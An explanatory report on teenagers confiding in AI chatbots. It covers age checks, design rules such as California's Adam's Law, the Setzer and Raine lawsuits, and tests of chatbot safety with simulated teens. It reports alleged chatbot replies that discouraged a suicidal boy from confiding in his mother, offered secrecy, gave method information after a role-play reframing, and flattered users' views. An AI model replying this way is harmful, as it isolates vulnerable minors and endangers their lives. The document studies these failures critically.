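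The company already has the messages, though, and must process them to reply. Predicting age puts that information to a new use and often adds a label to the account, but the teenager discloses nothing new. How much this matters depends on who may later get the records. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that a would-be buyer has bid $10 million for Character.AI's app and its stored conversations, on condition that nobody has to ask the users for permission again. Under such a sale, teenagers who had accepted Character.AI's privacy promises would have their conversations held by an owner they didn't choose.

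Some young people confide in a chatbot because nobody they know will find out. An identity check that asks for a passport or a selfie could put them off, even if the checker deletes the image. They might then talk to a person instead, tell nobody, or find a service with fewer safeguards. No study appears to have measured which of these is most common.

This objection is weaker where only adults have to prove their age. A teenager can keep using ChatGPT for Teens without doing so, so the check mainly affects adults who want the full version, including eighteen-year-olds who may value anonymity just as much. The objection has more force where the law requires everyone to verify their age. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* lists Italy among the places where users must do so before they can continue.

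In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Ambrose (2026) considers age verification an ineffective idea carried over from social media and prefers parental controls and safeguards against specific harms. Koh (2026), by contrast, argues in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors* that governments should make age checks compulsory.

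The main argument for age assurance is that the alternatives also have drawbacks. Without it, protections must either reach only teenagers who state their age truthfully or apply to everyone. Suppose 60 of the 100 minors in the example gave their real date of birth. Self-declaration would protect those 60 and restrict no adults. Treating everyone as a minor would protect all 100 and restrict all 900 adults, while the classifier would protect 90 and restrict 90 adults. Under California's Adam's Law, companies must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a minor.

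Some designs would protect users' privacy better. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* describes reusable age tokens. A user verifies their age once on their own device, which then sends each service only confirmation that they are, for example, over 18. Companies would not have to study conversations or hold identity documents, but somebody would still have to establish the user's age correctly.

The acceptable number of errors also depends on how a service restricts the people it treats as minors. If the teen version only stops a chatbot from claiming to have feelings, a company could give it to everyone with few drawbacks and wouldn't need to know anyone's age. If minors lose access to the chatbot, the 90 adults in the example lose it too, at least until they appeal, and teenagers have more reason to claim to be older.

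## Design limits and bans for minors

Once a service treats a user as a minor, it can show her occasional reminders, block her completely or do something in between. Since 2025, lawmakers in California, New York and Washington have proposed or passed rules covering most of this range. They have had little evidence to guide them, because hardly anyone has tested these measures on teenagers.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

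The mildest measure is a notice that the user is talking to a machine, often with a suggestion to take a break. The notice guards against deception, and the suggested break gives the user a chance to end a long conversation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first law on companion chatbots, requires both at least every three hours when the company knows the user is a minor. A federal bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would also require a suggested break after three hours, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026).

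Few teenagers would see a notice timed like this. Even the heaviest user in Aura's device logs averaged just under three hours a day on AI apps, though that user may have spent much longer on some evenings. A girl who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel would normally stop using it long before the notice appeared.

Most of those who did see the reminder would already know that the chatbot was artificial. Knowing this did not prevent grief among the Reddit writers Namvarpour and colleagues studied, or weaken the effect of approving replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that mandatory reminders may do little for people who knowingly sought out a chatbot.

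They also warn that reminders could hurt isolated users. Someone with nobody else to talk to may feel lonelier when she is reminded that her only confidant isn't a person. Some people confide in chatbots because no human is listening, so a reminder might also lead them to disclose more.

This argument rests on research into attachment to chatbots rather than a trial of reminders, so the harm, like the benefit, is unproven. Younger children may also be less sure than teenagers what a chatbot is, in which case a notice could correct a misunderstanding. Researchers could test that notice separately from a suggestion to take a break, which is less likely to upset anyone.

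### Limits on time and notifications

Time limits are meant to protect sleep and time that a teenager might otherwise spend with other people. California's newest chatbot law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, will end a minor's session after one hour by default. It also caps total use at two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Push notifications, which can draw users back to an app, will be off by default.

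No published study appears to have limited some teenagers' chatbot time and compared them with teenagers who had no limit. The heavier users in the OpenAI and MIT trial ended up slightly lonelier, but they chose how long to chat, so this doesn't show that a limit would have helped them.

A time limit also has little effect on confiding, which can take five minutes. It would interrupt a teenager who role-plays until two in the morning, but not one who tells a chatbot every evening what she used to tell her mother. A teenager who reaches the two-hour daily cap on one company's chatbot can still open another's. The provision has no exception for users in distress, so the cap could cut them off mid-conversation unless the company plans for this.

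### Limits on relational language and memory

Other rules let minors use chatbots but restrict how the chatbots talk. They are meant to prevent attachment and dependence by removing the cues that make a program seem like a friend or partner. Under Adam's Law, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to a minor that it is conscious, human or capable of emotion. They must also take such measures to stop it from simulating romantic interest, claiming that it understands the child because they have a special relationship, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

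These limits would probably still allow the relational chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment to say that being ignored must have hurt. But its statement that it hated what had happened claims an emotion, and its promise always to be there could count as encouraging reliance. The adolescents in that study felt less close to the chatbot that avoided such language, which is the best evidence that these limits would work as lawmakers intend. Most of them preferred the relational version, though, and nobody has tested whether teenagers who get the plainer version talk more to people.

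Restricting warmth would not necessarily improve advice about quarrels, since approval in a machine-like tone was just as influential in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Adam's Law also covers excessive praise and flattery, but a chatbot can take the user's side without praising her. For example, it can say "You had every right to be annoyed," which may be enough to stop her from apologizing.

Adam's Law also requires a companion's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default. Namvarpour and colleagues linked memory to the impression of a shared past, so a companion without it should feel less like a friend. A teenager upset about a quarrel would have to explain it again in each new conversation, and might find it easier to talk to someone who already knows the people involved. The law makes exceptions for information needed for the child's safety and, for users aged 16 and 17,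 for services that effectively prevent memory from weakening their protections.

Lawmakers justify rules against sexual and romantic role-play differently, relying mainly on the long-standing view that adults and companies should not engage children sexually. Most people accept this view without experimental evidence. Some teenagers use companions for romance or flirting, but no study described so far measured how this affected them.

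### Parental controls

Parental controls let a parent decide how strict the limits are. Under Adam's Law, only a parent can change the defaults on time, memory and notifications, and a parent can block access completely for a child under 16. Companies must actively promote these controls. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay as they are.

Ambrose prefers such controls to blanket bans because they don't cut children off from useful tools. A parent may know that one child is lonely and another just enjoys inventing stories, but a company can't easily tell the difference. However, Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to a federal bill on the subject. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, he argues that the bill would impose a single approach on all families.

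Parental controls only help if parents know their children are using AI, and Pew's survey suggests that many don't. Fixed default limits still protect those children, but nobody adjusts the limits to suit each child.

Selçuk and colleagues' results suggest that rules in themselves have little effect on how much adolescents confide in their parents, but that those who feel overcontrolled tell their parents less. A time limit may therefore make little difference to what teenagers share if a parent explains it, but they could confide less if they resent it. Setting up parental controls might also start a conversation about why a teenager uses a chatbot.

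Parental controls give the most power to parents, whom some teenagers are trying to avoid. A caregiver who had ignored a fifteen-year-old's request for help could switch off the teenager's AI companion without offering anything in its place.

### Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat

The strictest measure is to remove the companion. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then ended their access in late November, though they could still use its characters in stories and videos. This prevents attachment and romantic role-play on the service, provided that the company correctly identifies minors.

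Perhaps two million minors lost their companions, and nobody appears to have published figures on what they did next. Some may have turned to friends, and others may have claimed to be adults, changed apps or lost interest. Popular alternatives were available, as PolyBuzz and ChatGPT had more young users than Character.AI in Aura's logs from before the ban. Similar logs from the months before and after the ban could show whether the same children opened other apps, but not whether they confided more in people.

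Losing a companion can itself be distressing, as the Reddit writer who kept renewing a subscription feared. Supporters of a ban could fairly reply that such strong attachments are a reason to act before more teenagers form them. That is a stronger argument for keeping new users out than for cutting off existing users without help.

### California's three bills

California has tried most of these approaches within a year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The law exempts customer service bots, bots limited to a video game and simple voice assistants. Eichen and Leong expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots, which matters because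 most teenagers who confide in AI seem to use general-purpose ones.

SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under the protocol, users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm must be referred to a crisis service. For users known to be minors, the law also requires the three-hour reminders, a disclosure that the chatbot is AI, and reasonable measures to prevent it from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

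On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering a child a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of, among other things, encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, offering therapy without professional supervision, having sexual conversations, or putting validation of the user ahead of accuracy or safety (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto*, 2025).

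Newsom supported the aim but thought the restrictions were so broad that they might lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products. He also argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely. An industry coalition had illustrated the problem with such broad restrictions using the example of a chatbot whose weight-loss tips could encourage disordered eating in a user who hasn't mentioned having an eating disorder. Since a language model can produce almost any text, a company could hardly prove that its chatbot was not foreseeably capable of a harmful reply.

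In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed a costly lobbying campaign for the veto of AB 1064, a bill it had sponsored. It then joined OpenAI, a company the bill would have regulated, in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. The two dropped the measure after child safety advocates and other groups criticised it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Legislators instead built on the measure's framework in SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law is named in memory of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT.

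Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and counts everyone under 18 as a child. Its main legal difference from AB 1064 is that companies must take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, so one bad reply doesn't automatically make a chatbot illegal for minors. The table compares Adam's Law with SB 243.

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the protections for minors | Users the company knows are minors | Users found to be under 18, or everyone |
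| Reminders that it is AI | At least every three hours | Periodically in long conversations, in child-friendly language |
| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours a day by default |
| Memory and push notifications | No rule | Off by default, with some exceptions for memory |
| Claims of emotion, romance or a special relationship | No rule | Reasonable measures to prevent them |
| Outside scrutiny | Yearly figures on crisis referrals from July 2027 | Independent audits from 2029 |
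| Private lawsuits | Anyone injured, for at least $1,000 per violation | Children who suffer actual harm, for actual damages |

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, companies must also assess its risks to children and take steps to reduce them. They must consider foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. If a teenager gradually confided less in her family, that would be very unlikely to count as severe harm.

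Some of the rules on behaviour come closer to addressing that problem. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from telling a professional or suitable adult about health or safety concerns, and from encouraging a child to hide her use of the chatbot. But outside a crisis, nothing requires a chatbot to suggest talking to anyone, so a companion that talked with a girl every night and never mentioned her parents could probably comply.

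Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Children or their parents can sue over violations of many of the duties, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, probably including most dedicated companion apps, are exempt from audits until 2032.

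The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July. As written, for those six months California's chatbot law will not require the three-hour reminder or specific measures against sexually explicit images for minors. The crisis protocol stays in force throughout.

Legislators also weakened the bill's oversight during the summer. The June version, as the Assembly committee summarised it, required yearly audits, allowed punitive damages and gave qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. The final law requires audits only every two years after the first, doesn't mention punitive damages and omits the researchers' access. The data might have supplied some of the missing evidence on whether these limits work.

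### New York, Congress and other countries

New York goes further than California in restricting what a chatbot can say. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Under the bill that passed the legislature, as summarized by the law firm Fox Rothschild, a chatbot may not, among other things, imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the minor, present replies as its own opinions, make emotional appeals, or flatter the user.

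A companion could hardly act as a friend under these rules. Even a general assistant would have to be careful when a girl asks whether she was wrong in a quarrel with a friend, since she is asking for an opinion. It could still explain how her friend might see the quarrel, which may be more useful to her than an opinion.

New York's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Levy says the penalties could also include shutting down a chatbot and destroying data.

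In Congress, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. That vote did not make the bill law, and at the end of October Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

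The House took a milder approach when it passed the KIDS Act, which includes the SAFE BOTs Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. EDUCAUSE's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026) called the bill's prospects in the Senate uncertain. If it became law, the three-hour break would become a national rule just as California replaced its own version with stricter limits.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025 and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor their companions' effects on children. The commission can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and they impose no limits on the chatbots. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming that ChatGPT had harmed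 children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws.

Other countries have relied on broader laws. Australia's online safety regulator registered industry codes in September 2025 that cover AI companions from March 2026. Companies must keep children from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm, and check users' ages on high-risk services. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to order the maker of Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no effective age check. It fined the company €5 million in 2025. Neither approach directly addresses whether teenagers confide less in people.

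### The argument over bans

Common Sense Media's case for keeping AI companions from minors concerns the product's design more than individual bad replies. Its coalition argues in the legislature's analysis of AB 1064 that companies deliberately simulate intimacy to keep users engaged, and that children are especially vulnerable because they readily form attachments and find it harder to tell simulated relationships from real ones. Common Sense Media's tests also found that companions easily produced sexual content and dangerous advice. If the product's appeal causes the harm, warnings and time limits will reduce the harm but not eliminate it. Nearly 70 organisations supported the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025).

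The coalition's use of survey evidence is less convincing. It counts choosing to confide something serious in AI instead of a person among users' "negative experiences". But Robb and Mann asked teenagers only whether they had done this, not whether they regretted it. For a teenager with nobody suitable to talk to, confiding in AI may have been a good experience.

That teenager is the strongest reason to doubt a ban. In Surgo Health's survey, most of the small group who used AI for their mental health said they were in that position. TechNet, an association of technology executives, also argued that AB 1064 threatened crisis help as well as learning tools. Its members have a commercial interest in young users, but the concern doesn't depend on their motives.

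Supporters of a ban can reply that comfort from a chatbot may not last, as Hu's results for students with little human support suggest. A ban on companions might also leave general assistants available for advice. But a general assistant that remembers its users and replies warmly may count as a companion, depending on how the ban defines one. A ban also would not provide the counsellor or helpful adult these teenagers lack.

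Opponents also object on grounds of free expression. In *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, written for the internet trade association NetChoice, Lilly (2025) included AB 1064 among several bills that he said would undermine free expression. Civil liberties and privacy groups have called the GUARD Act's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. A company facing heavy penalties may block more than the law requires, including a teenager's questions about sexuality or abuse. Adam's Law partly addresses this by stating that its limits on chatbot behaviour don't prohibit age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. Its supporters can also argue that forbidding a chatbot to say it loves a child doesn't restrict what the child can ask.

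Teenagers may also move from companies that obey the law to less careful services, such as apps run from abroad without age checks. Almost any restriction could have this effect, and its supporters can answer that inconvenience alone will put off many casual users. But the most attached teenagers, whom a ban is chiefly meant to protect, have the most reason to look for a replacement.

*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted from state rules. If a law covered Replika but not the assistant on a teenager's phone, she could continue the same conversation with the assistant, without the law's protections.

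## How chatbots respond when a teenager reports danger

The deaths of two American boys, Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, drew public attention to what chatbots say to suicidal teenagers. Both had confided in a chatbot for months, and their parents sued the chatbot companies. California named its newest chatbot law after Raine. The court filings quote the conversations at length, giving an unusually close view of the chatbots' replies. But the families' lawyers chose the quotations, and no court has decided whether the chatbots contributed to the deaths. Suicide usually has several causes, and only some of them appear in a chat log.

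### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died in February 2024, about ten months after he began using Character.AI. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised the allegations of his mother, Megan Garcia, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The judge had to treat them as true to decide whether the case could go ahead, so the summary is not a finding of fact.

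By this account, Sewell talked to several characters, including one that presented itself as a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of them and felt he had fallen in love with it. He told this character that the world was cruel and he was meaningless in it, but that he would keep living and try to get back to her. He also asked it not to hurt itself "either", which suggests that hurting himself had come up before. *The New York Times* reported in October 2024 that he had told the character he sometimes thought about killing himself. It answered, still in its role, that it would not let him hurt himself or leave it.

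The character also asked him to stay faithful and not to encourage romantic interest from other women. That would steer him away from girls his own age, but in the messages quoted in the order, the character neither encouraged nor discouraged talking to his parents. His parents noticed that he was spending more time alone in his room and had left the school basketball team. They took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and thought social media was the cause.

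In late February his parents took his phone away for the rest of the school year. Five days later he found it and wrote to the character that he would come home to her. The chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible, and when he asked what would happen if he came right now, it urged him to. He died shortly afterwards. These messages contain no mention of death and would fit a story about separated lovers. Someone who knew how he had been feeling might have understood them differently.

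The defendants argued mainly that the constitutional right to free speech barred the claims and that the app was not a product. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app maker, reports that Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in it, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than ideas expressed in it.

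The parties agreed on a settlement in principle in January 2026, and Garcia dropped the case for good on 15 October. The terms are not on the public docket. Her settlement appears to have been one of many, since a New York plaintiff described her own as part of a global settlement with the same defendants and numerous other claimants. Two parents in Texas ended their case a week later. Their complaint alleged that after a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a character expressed some understanding for children who kill their parents. No court ruled on whether this was true.

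Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, and its chief executive blamed legal and regulatory difficulties, among other problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The service now seems likely to survive. On 2 December, the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models, and that the platform would keep operating (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

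### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a Californian, died at 16 in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. A couple of months later he was telling it that he was lonely and anxious, felt no happiness, and felt nothing after the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. He also wrote that he lived for his family and wanted to see how their lives unfolded. In December he told it that he found the possibility of suicide calming.

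By March 2025 he was telling ChatGPT about suicide attempts and had written that nobody else knew of them. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and later offered to help him write a farewell letter. It also quotes several replies about his family:

- When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people see, whereas it had seen everything and was still his friend.
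- He had tried to get his mother to notice an injury, and she said nothing. ChatGPT replied that this must feel like confirmation of his worst fears, and that he was not invisible to it.
- After he described a difficult conversation with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT called it wise, for now, not to open up to her about this kind of pain.
- When he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would stop him, it asked him not to, and suggested that their chat be the first place where someone really saw him.

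ChatGPT also offered to help him think about who might be safest to talk to, but added that the two of them could keep the matter to themselves. If these quotations are fair, some replies steered him away from his family when he was considering turning to them.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company said that the chatbot had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also said that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used ChatGPT, and had told the chatbot that he repeatedly reached out to people who ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing and accused OpenAI of finding fault with everyone else, including Adam.

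In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint quotes selected parts of the chats without enough context, but does not deny that ChatGPT sent the quoted messages. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and added in December that the family wanted only a portion of them to stay sealed.

Much of what the two sides say could be true at once. Even according to the complaint, when Adam announced an intention to kill himself, ChatGPT gently suggested reaching out for help and then carried on talking. Neither the more than 100 such suggestions, spread over thousands of chats, nor a handful of terrible replies shows what the rest of its replies were like. The complaint's count of 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as Adam made, presumably includes warnings and referrals.

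The accounts of whom Adam told are also compatible, because he may have shown people he was in distress without telling them about the attempts. He had talked to his mother about his mental health, so he had not stopped confiding in her altogether. Nobody can know whether he would have told her more without ChatGPT.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The Raines' case has not reached a verdict. In February 2026, a judge of the Superior Court of California ordered that it be coordinated with eleven other suits against OpenAI, and paused all twelve until a trial judge was assigned (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The petition for coordination, filed by families and users in other cases, alleges that ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner, flattery and constant availability could replace human relationships.

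Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen such suits by July and that lawyers expected 50 or more. The litigation could last for years. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that also represents the Raines, announced further suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the group expects its new cases to join the coordinated proceeding, while nine states pursue similar claims in their own courts. As of 25 October, Moen found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

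Lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots fail, because people sue when something has gone wrong. When a chatbot persuades a boy to wake his mother, nobody has a reason to sue. Some failures may also go unnoticed. The Raines found Adam's conversations only when they searched his devices after his death, and other families may never have looked. OpenAI's figures give some idea of how many people show signs of suicidal intent when talking to a chatbot. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people of all ages each week.

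### Tests with simulated teenagers

Researchers can get a less selective picture by posing as teenagers and sending the same messages to many chatbots. The psychiatrist Andrew Clark used this method in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, published in 2025. He invented three troubled teenagers, each of whom asked a chatbot to support two harmful or unwise plans, such as dropping out of school, avoiding all human contact for a month or pursuing a relationship with an older teacher. He presented all six plans to ten chatbots, including general assistants, companions and bots built for mental health support.

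The ten chatbots explicitly endorsed the plan in 19 of the 60 cases, or 32%. Four of them endorsed at least half of the plans, and none opposed all six. Clark counted only direct support for a plan as a failure, so a chatbot would have passed if it sympathised and changed the subject, or if it objected but never suggested telling a parent.

Ten chatbots are too few for a firm comparison between types, but Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested 25 in a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2025. They used simulated teenagers who disclosed suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault or a drug problem. General assistants responded appropriately more than four-fifths of the time, and companions only about a fifth of the time. One likely reason is that companions are instructed to stay in character, and a chatbot playing a boyfriend would break character by giving a helpline number. General assistants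 also come mostly from large companies with more staff to work on safety.

That difference matters less than it might seem for most teenagers who confide in AI, because they appear to use general assistants. One inappropriate reply in five would also be a high rate if it held for real disclosures of assault or suicidal thoughts.

General assistants did worse when testers pressed them for harmful information. For *Fake Friend*, published in August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It then sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for programmers and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. Some prompts asked for advice that no careful adult would give, so the 53% does not apply to a girl who writes that she hates her body. The programmers' interface may also lack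 protections that the app has.

Simulated teenagers differ from real ones in ways that could bias the results in either direction. A researcher follows a script and states the problem clearly enough for others to score the answer, whereas a real teenager may mention it briefly between homework questions and stop replying if the answer embarrasses her. But testers keep pushing for a harmful answer when many teenagers would have accepted a sensible one. Nobody in the tests was in danger, so the tests measured whether a reply met a standard, not whether it helped. The companies have replaced the models since 2025, so none of these percentages describes a chatbot teenagers would use today.

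### Why long conversations go wrong

Most of these tests used short exchanges, whereas Sewell and Adam talked to chatbots for months. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab published a risk assessment of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support for teenagers. The chatbots often replied well to a single explicit message about suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations that resembled real use, they missed signs of illness that were spread over several messages, and their replies got worse.

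Part of the risk comes from the number of worrying messages a teenager sends. Suppose a chatbot replies safely to 99 of every 100 such messages, and each reply is independent. A teenager who sends ten has a 90% chance of getting only safe replies, but one who sends a hundred has only a 37% chance. According to the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm.

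In a real conversation, a language model continues a text that includes its own earlier replies, so poor replies can make later ones worse. If it has acted for weeks as a loyal confidant who never raises the alarm, the most natural continuation is another reply of the same kind. The developer's safety training counteracts this, but it may have relied mostly on short conversations. In August 2025, on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, yet give an answer that breaks its own rules after many messages over a long time.

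Indirect hints are also difficult because many services use a separate program to score each message for danger, and a message can be harmless on its own but alarming in context. Sewell's messages about coming home are an example. The Raines allege that an image Adam uploaded on the night he died got a risk score of zero, although the system had months of messages about suicide to compare it with. They also allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. A program that tracked flagged messages over time could have detected the increase even if it scored individual messages wrongly.

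Role-play makes it unclear who is speaking. When a teenager writes that her character wants to die, she may be writing a story, or she may be describing herself in a less embarrassing way, like the Reddit writer who explained panic through a scene. Treating every sad story as an emergency would make a chatbot useless for fiction and probably annoy most of its users, but a chatbot that accepts every fictional frame will miss some real disclosures. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT at first resisted one of Adam's questions and offered crisis resources, then answered after he said it was for a character.

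Sycophancy adds to the danger, because a chatbot that takes a user's side in a quarrel may also agree that life is hopeless or that nobody at home would understand. Adam, for example, was hurt that his mother hadn't noticed, and ChatGPT supported his interpretation rather than suggesting that she might not have seen the mark.

### Companies' own measurements

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published results in December 2025 that show how much the length and history of a conversation affect a model's replies. It tested replies to single messages that showed clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and replies over longer simulated conversations. In a harder test, a newer model took over partway through real conversations that had begun with older versions of Claude. The new model reads the older replies as its own, so it has to change course if they were poor. The table shows how often each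 model behaved appropriately.

| Model | Single message with clear risk | Longer simulated conversation | Real conversation continued partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 86% | 70% |

The longer tests show a large improvement within a few months, although the oldest model seemed almost as safe as the newer ones when tested on single messages. Even the best of these models fell short in 14% of simulated conversations. Anthropic wrote the standard for appropriate behaviour and used the hardest cases it could find, so the percentages do not measure how often Claude fails ordinary users. Claude is also meant for adults, and the tests were not specific to teenagers.

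OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated version of its GPT-5 model followed the company's guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. It said reliability in long conversations was above 95%. The two companies' figures can't be compared, because each chose its own conversations and decided what to count as a good reply. A low score on a company's difficult cases may reflect a demanding test rather than a dangerous chatbot. Both companies have since released several newer models.

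### Conversations that lead to help

In a study published in 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them said, without being asked about it, that the chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. They were adults describing their own past, and people whom Replika had failed badly were less likely to be in the survey. Their accounts are still evidence, as much as the lawsuits are.

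There are fewer similar accounts from teenagers. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, some children said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. Neither the survey nor the Reddit post about recognising a sexual assault shows whether anyone then got help.

A company can count how often its chatbot mentions the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which people in the United States can call or text at any hour, but it usually can't tell whether the user then called or texted. Researchers could ask teenagers a few days later, with their consent, whether they had contacted a helpline or told somebody at home. Court cases mostly document failures. A study would have the opposite problem, and record only successes, if it left out teenagers who ignored the suggestion or stopped using the chatbot after getting it.

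## What a chatbot owes a teenager who confides in it

Anyone would expect a chatbot to give a suicidal teenager at least a helpline number. It is harder to say what it should offer a teenager who is unhappy but not suicidal, or one who is being hurt by the parent the company would normally contact. A program can't owe anybody anything, so any duty falls on the company that runs it. The company meets or neglects that duty partly through the chatbot's replies.

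### The argument for a duty of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming someone. American and English law generally don't require strangers to rescue each other, but a person who takes on the task of helping may be liable for doing it carelessly. The argument that chatbot companies owe minors such a duty has four premises:

1. The service invites teenagers to confide in it.
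2. Teenagers rely on its replies.
3. The company can foresee that bad replies will harm some of them.
4. The company can reduce that harm at a reasonable cost.

The first premise is plainly true of companion apps, which offer the user a friend or partner. A general assistant also invites disclosure, even if its developer offered only help with homework and recipes, because it usually sympathises with a boy whose friends have dropped him and asks what happened. In Common Sense Media's tests for its 2026 risk assessment, *Claude*, the assistant asked follow-up questions in the vast majority of exchanges. A developer could object that a library doesn't take on a counsellor's duties because a reader starts crying at one of its desks, but an assistant, unlike a desk, replies and encourages the user to say more.

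The objection does limit how much the company owes. People wouldn't blame a school librarian for not giving therapy to pupils who tell her their troubles, because she never promised it, but they would blame her if she advised a frightened girl to keep quiet or did nothing after hearing about a suicide plan. Similarly, the developer of a general assistant owes teenagers less than a company that sells companionship does, but it still owes them something.

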